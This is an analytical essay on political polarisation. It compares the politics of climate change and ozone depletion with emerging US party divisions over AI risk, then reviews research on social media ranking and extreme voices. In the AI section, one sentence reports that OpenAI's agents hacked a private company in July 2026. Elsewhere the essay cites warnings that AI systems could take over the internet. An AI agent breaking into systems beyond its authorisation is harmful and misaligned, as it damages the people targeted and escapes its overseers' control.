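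Merkley and Stecula compared news coverage with nearly 200 polls and found that Republican scepticism about climate change tended to rise after Democratic messages on it became more common. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical of it. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they were not a random sample. A third factor could also explain the polling pattern, such as a proposed law that made Democrats speak up and Republicans object.

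George Marshall, who founded the charity Climate Outreach, replied that counting messages doesn't measure how persuasive they are. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, he argued that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who keeps adding caveats. The count also covers news reports but not the private lobbying or campaign money that Weart describes.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because Merkley and Stecula accept that industry's campaign may have influenced Republican politicians. Those politicians could then have influenced voters. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) provides good evidence that politicians did influence voters. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical of climate change, but no more sceptical of evolution, which politicians discussed much less. If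 conservatives were rejecting science because it offended their values, following the news should have made little difference to their views on either subject. The influence of politicians on voters is therefore better established than any direct influence of industry on voters. Whether Republican politicians would have taken the same position without industry's money is much harder to test.

### Why ozone depletion took a different course

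In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers disputed the theory, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists were still confirming the cause in 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. President Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it in March 1988 by 83 votes to none.

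Scholars explain the difference in several ways. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared the ozone and climate treaties in 2007, emphasised American self-interest. Official estimates suggested that cutting CFCs would save the country far more in avoided skin cancers than it cost, whereas the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, looked expensive and seemed to offer the country little benefit. The economist Scott Barrett pointed to the ozone treaty's limits on trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave much of the credit to scientists and to American leadership.

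The industry was also small and easier to win over. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. It publicly backed international limits in 1986 and promised to stop production shortly after the Senate vote. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and oil and coal companies had no similar replacement ready.

Republicans were not entirely united on ozone. Some of Reagan's officials resisted the treaty, and in 1995 House Republicans introduced bills to repeal or delay the ban on CFCs. The bills failed, and by then industry had largely switched to other chemicals. The treaty's timing may also have helped, since it came before the public had sorted by party on any of the environmental problems Guber studied.

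### The argument that AI is on the same path

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay written soon after Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, used Guber's findings to warn that the same polarisation could happen with AI. Opinions on AI did not yet follow existing political loyalties, it observed, so there was still time to prevent it. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, lists other similarities, including fear of a point of no return and a shortage of political will more than of technical solutions. Those similarities don't imply that the parties will divide, because ozone depletion was a global problem that needed political will too. The argument for a party division needs these premises:

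1. Climate change divided the public because party leaders took opposing positions, and an industry with much to lose supported one side.
2. Party leaders and industry are now doing the same with AI.
3. Public opinion on AI has begun to move as it did on climate change.
4. AI does not differ from climate change in any way that would stop the process.

It would follow that Democrats and Republicans will end up about as far apart on AI as they are on climate change.

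Premise 1 is well supported as far as leaders are concerned, though the exact role of industry is uncertain.

Premise 2 is only partly true. President Trump has taken a clear position, but more than a dozen Republican lawmakers have publicly disagreed with him, and Democrats have not agreed on a remedy. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also offered a softer reading of the word "hoax", telling reporters that Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years" (quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). Republicans who accept that reading can still vote for safety rules.

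Industry is also divided, and OpenAI's leaders have taken different sides. The main pro-industry network campaigns mostly for light regulation, which is different from paying people to dispute the evidence of danger. The president has a financial interest. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that he has spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle.

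Premise 3 has some support, but the party gap is still small. In Pew's June 2026 survey, party accounted for only about 0.4% of the variance in opinion on AI, a smaller share than for climate change in 2001. For the belief that global warming has begun, the same formula gives about 1% in 2001, 17% in 2010 and 29% in 2026, assuming two parties of equal size.

But opinion on AI has moved faster. The party gap in Pew's surveys swung by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, while the largest two-year change in McCright and Dunlap's climate series was 13 points, between 2007 and 2009. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough. A better early sign, which pollsters could look for now, would be a party gap that is much wider among people who say they understand AI well than among those who don't.

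Premise 4 is the weakest. AI may cause sudden and obvious harm, as when OpenAI's agents hacked a private company in July 2026, whereas climate change mostly makes bad weather more likely. It is unclear how much visible harm would affect public concern. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins) found that extreme weather had no effect on overall concern between 2002 and 2010. Gallup found that worry rose by at least 5 points in each of three unusually warm winters between 2012 and 2017. Three winters are a small sample, and people may find a deliberate break-in by software more frightening than a warm winter.

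Warnings about AI also have much shorter deadlines than warnings about climate change. indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* reports Amodei's view that a swarm of AI systems could be capable of taking over the whole internet within six months to a year. A former Anthropic researcher said AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. If those dates pass without a disaster, sceptics will say the warnings were false, much as Trump already says of global warming. If a disaster happens first, the party that dismissed the danger may have to change its position quickly. Either outcome could make the politics of AI less like those of climate change, where neither side has faced such a clear test.

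The argument therefore supports a forecast that the party gap on AI will probably widen while Trump is president, but not that it will exceed 50 points.

### AI beside four earlier disputes

The table compares AI with climate change, ozone depletion and two disputes from the previous section. The entries on parties refer to the United States.

| | AI risk | Climate change | Ozone depletion | Nuclear power | GM crops |
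|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the warning | AI researchers and heads of AI firms | Climate scientists | Atmospheric chemists | Environmentalists and dissenting scientists | Environmental and consumer groups |
| Interests at stake | AI firms, their investors and workers | Fossil fuel companies and most users of energy | A few chemical companies | Power companies | Seed companies and farmers |
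| Expert agreement | Low on the odds of catastrophe | Over 99% on human causes | High on the threat from CFCs | Mostly in favour of the technology | Mostly that approved crops are safe to eat |
| Visibility of harm | Some incidents, no catastrophe | Gradual and hard to tie to single events | A measured loss over Antarctica | Rare accidents | No proven harm from eating approved crops |
| Speed | Sharp changes in opinion within two years | About 50 years from first warnings to a wide party gap | 13 years from warning to treaty | About 20 years from first reactor to party division | Strict European rules within ten years of sale |
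| Party alignment | Small gap that has changed direction | Very wide gap | Little division over the treaty | Moderate, stable gap | Almost none |
| Rivalry with other states | Strong, with China | Disputes over who must cut emissions | Weak | Strong over weapons, weaker over reactors | Trade disputes with Europe |

Expert agreement doesn't seem to keep an issue from dividing the parties. Experts agree most firmly on climate change, and the parties are furthest apart on it. News coverage reflected that agreement. Merkley and Stecula's essay reports that almost 60% of relevant climate coverage carried messages from experts who supported the scientific consensus, compared with about 30% for GM crops and under 10% for nuclear power.

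AI researchers agree much less about the risks of AI than climate scientists do about climate change. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Those answers are now old. Even if researchers came to agree, the experience with climate change suggests that party leaders could still divide the public.

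The biggest difference between AI and ozone depletion is rivalry with other states. Concern about competitors also affected climate policy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from new commitments or seriously harmed the economy. Senators of both parties agreed on this at a time when their voters had barely divided over climate change. The race with China could likewise unite the parties against slowing AI development rather than divide them.

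### What is new about AI

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for ruinous regulation. DuPont is a partial example, because it supported limits on a product whose market it dominated. But DuPont could sell a replacement, while an AI company that slows down has no similar substitute. The AI dispute is the only one of these in which several heads of the leading firms asked for restraint while a president called the danger a hoax. Reagan and DuPont ended up on the same side over ozone.

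A party doesn't necessarily change its position when an industry does. McCright and Dunlap describe how many fossil fuel corporations, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science around the time of the Kyoto treaty. This angered conservative activists, who continued their attacks, and the gap between the parties grew to 41 points over the following decade. Republican voters may likewise follow Trump rather than AI executives, particularly if they come to see the executives as allies of the Democrats.

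The change in which party is more worried about AI is also unusual. No similar change happened with climate change, where Republicans' 1-point lead in 1998 was too small to mean much, or with nuclear power after the parties had divided. The change shows that neither party's supporters had a fixed view of AI that followed from their ideology.

### Whether AI is an ordinary case

A sceptic could accept all this and still regard AI as a normal party issue at an early stage. Guber draws on the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that the public divides by ideology only when leaders do. On that view, the differences of 2021 reflected weak opinions that people had formed without guidance from leaders, and that guidance unsurprisingly reversed them. AI in 2026 would then resemble climate change around 2001, when the gap between the parties was small and leaders had only recently made their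 positions clear.

This reading explains the reversal better than any theory that AI is unique. It also fits the finding that liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who usually follow politics most closely, moved furthest. But it doesn't fit the timing as well, because Democrats overtook Republicans before most leaders had said much about catastrophic risk. Some Democrats may simply have been reacting to Trump.

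A change in the president's party would help to separate these explanations. The parties kept their positions on climate change under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. If a Democrat wins in 2028 and Republicans become the more worried party again, concern about AI will look more like confidence in government, which shifts among each party's supporters depending on who is in power. If Democrats stay more worried under a Democratic president, the comparison with climate change will be much stronger.

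### Whether the cross-party alliances will last

Concern about AI has produced cross-party alliances that climate change now lacks, such as those between Hawley and Blumenthal in the Senate and between Sanders and Bannon outside the usual party channels. Optimists can point out that these alliances survived Trump's posts. The Republicans in them also distrust AI companies for their own reasons, rather than adopting a Democratic cause, which should make them harder to shame into following the party line.

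Republicans and Democrats once worked together on climate change too. In 2003, the Republican senator John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman secured a vote on their bill to limit emissions. McCain still supported limits when he ran for president in 2008, and eight House Republicans voted for the Democrats' climate bill in 2009. Within two years, supporting limits had become risky in Republican primaries. Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina, who had called for action on climate change, lost his primary by a wide margin in 2010, though he had also angered conservatives on other issues.

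The AI alliances have not yet faced the same test. The 2026 general election provided little evidence on this, given the swing to the Democrats. The 2028 primaries will be more informative because Republicans who want AI rules will have to defend them to Republican voters. Most of those voters currently want safety rules too, an advantage McCain and Inglis did not have by 2010.

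## Why social media might favour extreme voices

Some of the argument about AI reaches voters through social media, where Trump published his "hoax" posts and a former Anthropic researcher warned of extinction. A common complaint is that platforms amplify extreme voices. This could happen at several steps between writing a post and reading it, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

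### What counts as extreme, and compared with what

An **extreme voice** is a speaker whose views are far from public opinion or expert opinion, or whose tone is unusually hostile. Speakers often fit one of these descriptions but not the others. An American who thinks genetically modified food is worse for health agrees with about half the public but not with most scientific bodies. An insulting post that demands human control of AI is close to public opinion, unlike a courteous essay in favour of faster AI development.

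**Amplification** is the extra reach a platform's ranking gives a post compared with a stated alternative, usually a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. If 900 people see a post in a ranked feed and 600 would have seen it in a chronological one, the ranking has amplified it by 50%. If 900 people would have seen it either way, the ranking has not amplified it, however extreme it is. The choice of alternative matters because no feed is neutral. A chronological feed favours people who post often, so someone who posts fifty times a day can fill it without help from an algorithm.

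### Who posts

A small minority writes most of what people read about politics online. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content. In an article quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel puts their share of political tweets at roughly 97%. At that share, the average user in the 10% would write about 290 times as many political tweets as the average user in the other 90%. At a 90% share, they would write 81 times as many.

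There is some evidence that the small group of people who write on social media isn't a fair sample of everyone else, at least in tone. Knowt's *Funhouse Mirror Factory*, a set of study notes on a review that Van Bavel co-wrote, lists a finding that 3% of active accounts are toxic and produce 33% of all content. This figure is second-hand, so it needs some caution, and it measures hostility rather than how unusual a person's views are.

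Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people hold extreme views, and that 50 of them are among the 100 most active people. If those 100 most active people write 97% of political posts, and people with extreme views post as often as others in their group, people with extreme views will write about 49% of all political posts. A reader who took a chronological feed as a sample of public opinion would think extreme views were almost five times as common as they are, even though no ranking algorithm had amplified them.

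### What earns a response

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. The researchers counted words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, after adjusting for the author's number of followers and for any links or pictures. Purely moral words, such as "duty", made little or no difference.

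Moral-emotional language isn't always hostile. In tweets about same-sex marriage, when the slogan "love wins" was spreading, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. On climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets than positive ones. For gun control and climate change, the link between moral-emotional language and retweets was stronger among people who shared the poster's politics, so this language seems to help a post spread within a political camp more than between camps.

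Mentions of political opponents are more strongly linked with sharing than emotional language is. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other side, such as a rival politician's name, was associated with about 67% more shares or retweets. The increase was 99% for members of Congress and 41% for news outlets. Each negative word was associated with a 14% increase and each moral-emotional word with a 10% increase, while words about the author's own side had no significant association with sharing on average.

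A post can mention opponents without attacking them. One of the most widely shared posts from liberal outlets announced that Trump had been impeached. Rathje and colleagues infer hostility from readers' reactions, because each word about opponents was associated with more than twice as many "angry" responses on Facebook. The pattern may also depend on events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* analyses 62,118 Facebook posts from July 2024, when a gunman wounded Trump and President Biden left the presidential race. In those posts, expressions of solidarity with one's own side also drove engagement.

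These findings are correlations. Politicians may mention opponents most when the news is already dramatic. A platform's ranking may also have shown those posts to more people, which would raise the number of shares even if readers did not prefer them. Harris, Rathje and colleagues (2023) note that most research linking social media with polarisation is correlational too.

Experiments fill part of this gap. In *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) conclude that moral-emotional language affects what people intend to share. Participants saw partisans who shared such messages as more committed to their own side, but less open-minded and less worth including in a conversation across party lines. Sharing an angry post can therefore improve a person's standing among allies while making opponents less likely to listen.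 In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) tried to get beyond correlation using 43,932 headlines, and report that the effects of negative wording and of references to group identity add together.

Responses to a post can also change what its author writes next. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and trained software to recognise moral outrage in them. When a user's outraged tweets drew twice the usual number of likes and shares, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small, although it could build up over time. It was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

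The tweets alone can't prove that likes caused the outrage, but the same researchers also ran two experiments on an imitation of Twitter, with 240 people in total. Praise for outrage made people more likely to express it again. According to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, people with politically moderate networks were especially sensitive to likes and shares. Such feedback may make moderate people sound more hostile, whether or not their opinions change.

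### What ranking does with the response

**Engagement-based ranking** orders posts by how likely users are to click, reply, share or keep watching. It can put extreme posts first even if nobody designed it to prefer them. Suppose a platform shows two posts to 1,000 readers, 100 of whom hold extreme views, and ranks them by number of responses.

| | Moderate post | Extreme post |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the 100 extreme readers | 2 (2%) | 30 (30%) |
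| Responses from the other 900 readers | 18 (2%) | 4.5 (0.5%) |
| Total | 20 | 34.5 |

The extreme post ranks first, although more than 96% of readers ignore it and the moderate post is four times as popular among the 900. At these response rates, the extreme post would rank first even if as few as 51 of the 1,000 readers held extreme views.

The ranking also depends on how the platform scores posts. If it scored each post by its response rate in whichever group liked it less, the moderate post would rank higher, with 2% against 0.5%. The example may also be unrealistic in assuming that extreme readers are far more enthusiastic about the extreme post than anyone is about the moderate one.

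D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, measured how people actually respond and built a model of the feedback between readers and rankings. In the model, readers and news articles each have a political position from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). A reader sees a list of ten articles about the same event, two from each position. The reader clicks on one and may then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. The chance of clicking on a given article is proportional to

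β^(10 − r) × C

where r is the article's place in the list, β is the advantage of being one place higher, and C is the tendency of readers with that political position to choose articles with the article's position.

Each click then earns the article points, which decide its place in the list for later readers:

- a click without a highlight earns 1 point;
- a click with a highlight earns 1 + η points.

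Left, centre and right readers each have their own ranking. A click adds its full points to the ranking for the reader's own group, and (1 − λ) times as many to the rankings for the other groups. The parameter λ is therefore the degree of personalisation, while η is the reward for active engagement. When both are 0, everyone sees the same list, ordered by clicks alone. When λ is 1, each group's list depends only on what that group does.

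D'Ignazi and colleagues showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each place higher in the list made an article about 1.09 times as likely to get a click (β ≈ 1.09), so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to get one as the tenth, other things being equal. People tended to choose articles that matched their own position. After clicking, about 50% of readers on the extreme left and 47% on the extreme right said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. Many of these "extreme" readers called themselves moderate in general and held a strong position only on that topic.

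That difference in enthusiasm is much smaller than in the 1,000-reader example, but a large reward for highlights amplifies its effect on the ranking. With η at 100, an average click from a reader on the extreme left is worth 51 points, compared with 31 to 41 for one from a moderate or centrist. Extreme readers' favourite articles therefore move up the list, where less extreme readers on the same side are more likely to click on them.

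A second experiment tested this with 1,534 people and lists that changed in response to earlier participants. Some people saw a shared list ordered by clicks alone, while others saw a fully personalised list with the large reward for highlights. On the personalised lists, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly at the expense of centrist articles. Extreme-right articles ranked higher on the list for right-leaning readers (average place 3.2) than on the shared list (7.7). Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly.

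The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can make people read more extreme news, but it doesn't show that ranking by popularity always does so. Centrist articles ranked highest on the shared list, with an average place of 2.4. D'Ignazi and colleagues also changed personalisation and the reward for highlights at the same time, so only their simulations can separate the two effects. In the simulations, personalisation mattered more. The 1,000-reader example has no personalisation, so it illustrates only the weaker effect.

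"Extreme" here means little more than "clearly partisan". The category included articles from outlets rated "left" or "right" as well as "far left" or "far right", and the ratings were of outlets, regardless of an article's tone or accuracy. The 20% figure measures amplification relative to a shared list ordered by clicks, and comparing with a chronological feed might give a different number. Participants had to click on exactly one article, and the researchers did not test whether reading it changed anyone's opinion.

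D'Ignazi and colleagues think their model may help explain what happened after Facebook gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions in 2018. Rathje and colleagues had a similar worry about that change, because posts about political opponents drew especially many comments and angry reactions. Neither study had the data to test the change's effects.

### Similar distortions without a ranking algorithm

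In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) doubt that ranking is the main problem. They simulated a small platform with 500 users, each played by a language model given the profile of a real respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about the news, reposted other users' posts and chose whom to follow. More partisan users ended up with slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and reposts (0.09), but partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. Attention was very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of all reposts.

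This basic platform filled half of each user's feed with strangers' posts, favouring those with many reposts, so Larooij and Törnberg are not quite right to describe it as having no recommendation algorithm. Their better evidence comes from a version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order. Attention became more equal, and the most-followed user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. But the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger, so on that measure ranking by popularity had slightly reduced partisan users' advantage. They suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are unfiltered.

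Larooij and Törnberg trace partisans' advantage to reposting. A repost introduces an author to new people, some of whom become followers. If users mostly repost what provokes them, partisans gain more followers, and even a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts will favour them. Only one of the six changes that Larooij and Törnberg tried substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence. It gave priority to posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

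These results depend on language models behaving like people. The models may reproduce stereotypes of partisans from their training text. The link also almost disappeared in one of the five runs of the basic platform. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives the method some support. Its simulation of 13,835 artificial users produced results in the same direction as a comparable study of people. But that comparison was about adding verified news to feeds, so it reveals little about whether artificial users treat extreme posts as people would.

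The experiment with human readers is stronger evidence than the simulation, but its participants could not follow or repost anyone, so it could not have detected the process that Larooij and Törnberg describe. The two findings could both be right if some rankings add to the reach of extreme voices and a platform with no ranking would still favour them because of who posts and what people repost. Experiments on real platforms are needed to measure how much ranking and user behaviour each contribute.

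### What readers infer about everyone else

Even a reader who dislikes extreme posts may take them as a guide to what other people think. Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Van Bavel argue in a 2024 review that social media works like a funhouse mirror. The norms people see online tend to be more extreme than those offline, according to their abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content*. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people are wrong about what most others believe.

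People also misread individual posts. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing a tweet, and asked other people to judge this from the text. The observers saw more outrage than the writers reported. The error was larger among observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. This is another correlation, and it might arise because people who expect hostility are drawn to political arguments online.

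The same researchers then ran experiments to test the effects of this mistake. Overestimating individuals' outrage led participants to overestimate the outrage of the whole group. It also made them think that the group held more extreme views and that its members disliked the other side more. Social media could therefore make the public seem more polarised than it is, even to someone who never sees a false statement.

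Such mistakes may affect what people write. In their study of learned outrage, Brady and colleagues found that users' expressions of outrage depended on what was normal in their network as well as on their own preferences. Someone may therefore post more angrily to fit in with people who are less angry than they seem. According to the University of Bath article, a small, very active group can also mislead political parties by making a view look widely shared, and so influence the policies they adopt. A representative poll is a better guide for parties because it includes the many people who never post about politics.

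## What experiments on social media feeds have found

Ranking on Twitter (now X) has given angry and partisan posts more reach than a chronological feed would have. Evidence that this changes what people think or feel is much weaker. Some experiments have found small effects and others have found none.

### What ranking puts in front of people

Twitter began ranking its main feed by predicted relevance in 2016, but kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared these users with a random sample of those who had the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw posts by legislators from seven countries between April and August 2020, and measured amplification as the percentage by which ranking raised the share of people reached. Every major party gained from ranking. In six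 of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party on the right gained more than the largest on the left. In Canada, for example, ranking added 167% to the Conservatives' reach and 43% to the Liberals'. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. But when the researchers looked at politicians individually, they found no link between party and how much ranking helped.

These two results can both be true because each reader counts once towards a party's reach, however many of its politicians they see. Suppose ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 readers to 200. If one party's two politicians shared the same 100 readers before and have entirely different readers afterwards, the party's reach grows from 100 to 400, a gain of 300%. If another party's two politicians had separate readers before and share the same 200 afterwards, its reach stays at 200, even though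 each politician's audience doubled.

Huszár and colleagues also tested the common belief that ranking favours political extremes, and found no support for it. Far-left and far-right parties, such as Spain's Vox and Germany's Die Linke and AfD, generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country. Results for links to American news were mixed. By one company's ratings of media bias, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones. By another's, neutral outlets still gained less than most, but so did strongly left-wing ones.

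Most of these researchers worked for Twitter, which had used the same comparison over the years to improve its ranking. The chronological group was also not fully isolated from the ranking, since its members saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds. The researchers expect this to make their estimates too low.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tone of ranked and recent tweets. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts those users followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 of a standard deviation. Among political tweets, the ranked ones also expressed more anger, by 0.75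 of a standard deviation. Users said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

Participants also said whether they wanted to see each tweet. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but wanted political tweets from the ranked feed less than those from the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the reader's opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Democrats made up 56% of the sample, more than their share of Twitter users.

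Whether ranking amplifies extreme voices depends on what "extreme" means. Twitter's ranking in 2020 did not especially amplify parties far from the political centre, while its ranking in 2023 did amplify hostile posts. These findings are compatible, because a politician from a moderate party can write an angry post. The ranking may also have changed between those years, since Elon Musk bought the company in that time.

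A later audit, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), found that X's default feed showed more content from the AfD than from any other German party, and over-represented both ends of the party spectrum. The audit compared how often politicians appeared in the feed with how often they posted, whereas Huszár's study used a chronological feed for comparison. The contrast between the 2020 and 2025 results may therefore not be entirely due to changes at X.

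The extra reach of right-wing accounts could also have causes other than an algorithm that favours right-wing views. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an audit of real users' feeds shortly before Twitter became X, attributes it more to agitating posts and attention from the platform's owner, both of which were associated with greater exposure.

X's scoring rule suggests how agitating posts might gain an advantage. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version that the company published in March 2023. A model predicted the probability of each possible reaction to a post, and the system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results:

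score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(repost) + 0.5 × P(like) + …

One expected reply therefore counted as much as 27 expected likes. If only these two reactions counted, a provocative post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like would score 0.32. A popular post with a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 30% chance of a like would score about 0.22. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, but a reply can also be an insult.

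In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the value of a reply to 5.0. If the weight for likes stayed the same, the popular post in this example would now come first. All the experiments on X described here tested older versions of its ranking.

### Whether the feed changes opinions or feelings

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From late September to late December, a randomly chosen group on each platform was given a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

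In other experiments with Meta during that election, researchers showed people fewer reshared posts, less content from like-minded sources or no political advertisements. They also found no effect on polarisation.

In a 2024 comment in Science, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected to the timing of the chronological-feed experiment, pointing out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which the experiment used as its comparison. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that the results might have differed without the changes, but maintained that their findings held.

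The experiment was a fair test of the ranking that Facebook used in those months, but it can't show what the usual ranking would have done. This limitation most directly affects the finding about untrustworthy sources. It also somewhat weakens the null result on attitudes, because a comparison with a temporarily milder feed could miss a polarising effect of the usual one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest another reason why switching off a feed's ranking algorithm might have no effect. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, the researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, the default, before it began.

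People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on current political questions, by 0.12 of a standard deviation. For instance, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching in the other direction had no such effect. Neither switch significantly changed people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party.

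Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what each feed contained. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts rose by much less. Political activists' share was about 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked one, while that of news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more accounts belonging to conservative activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, they would still have seen about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched, because they would still have been following the accounts they had added.

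This explanation is plausible, but the important results rest on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study. They were older and better educated than the other participants, and used the platform more. Adjusting for such differences did not change the findings, but people who deliberately avoid the default feed may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

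The opinion shift came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. A feed could therefore widen the gap between the parties on an issue without increasing affective polarisation.

Other researchers have changed the order of posts within a ranked feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of hostile political posts on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title. They used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

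The experiment took place in July and August 2024 with 1,256 American users, and the changes to their feeds lasted a week. In one trial, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut the group's exposure by 91%. In the other, they added about 11 hostile posts a day to the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than people with unaltered feeds, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans responded in similar ways.

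Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. The final survey took place the day after the study ended, so nobody knows how long the shifts lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were using X but not in the final survey. The hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, which casts some doubt on the idea that X's ranking favours hostile posts because people react to them more.

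Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
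- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted common ideas about each party, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
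- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political leanings.

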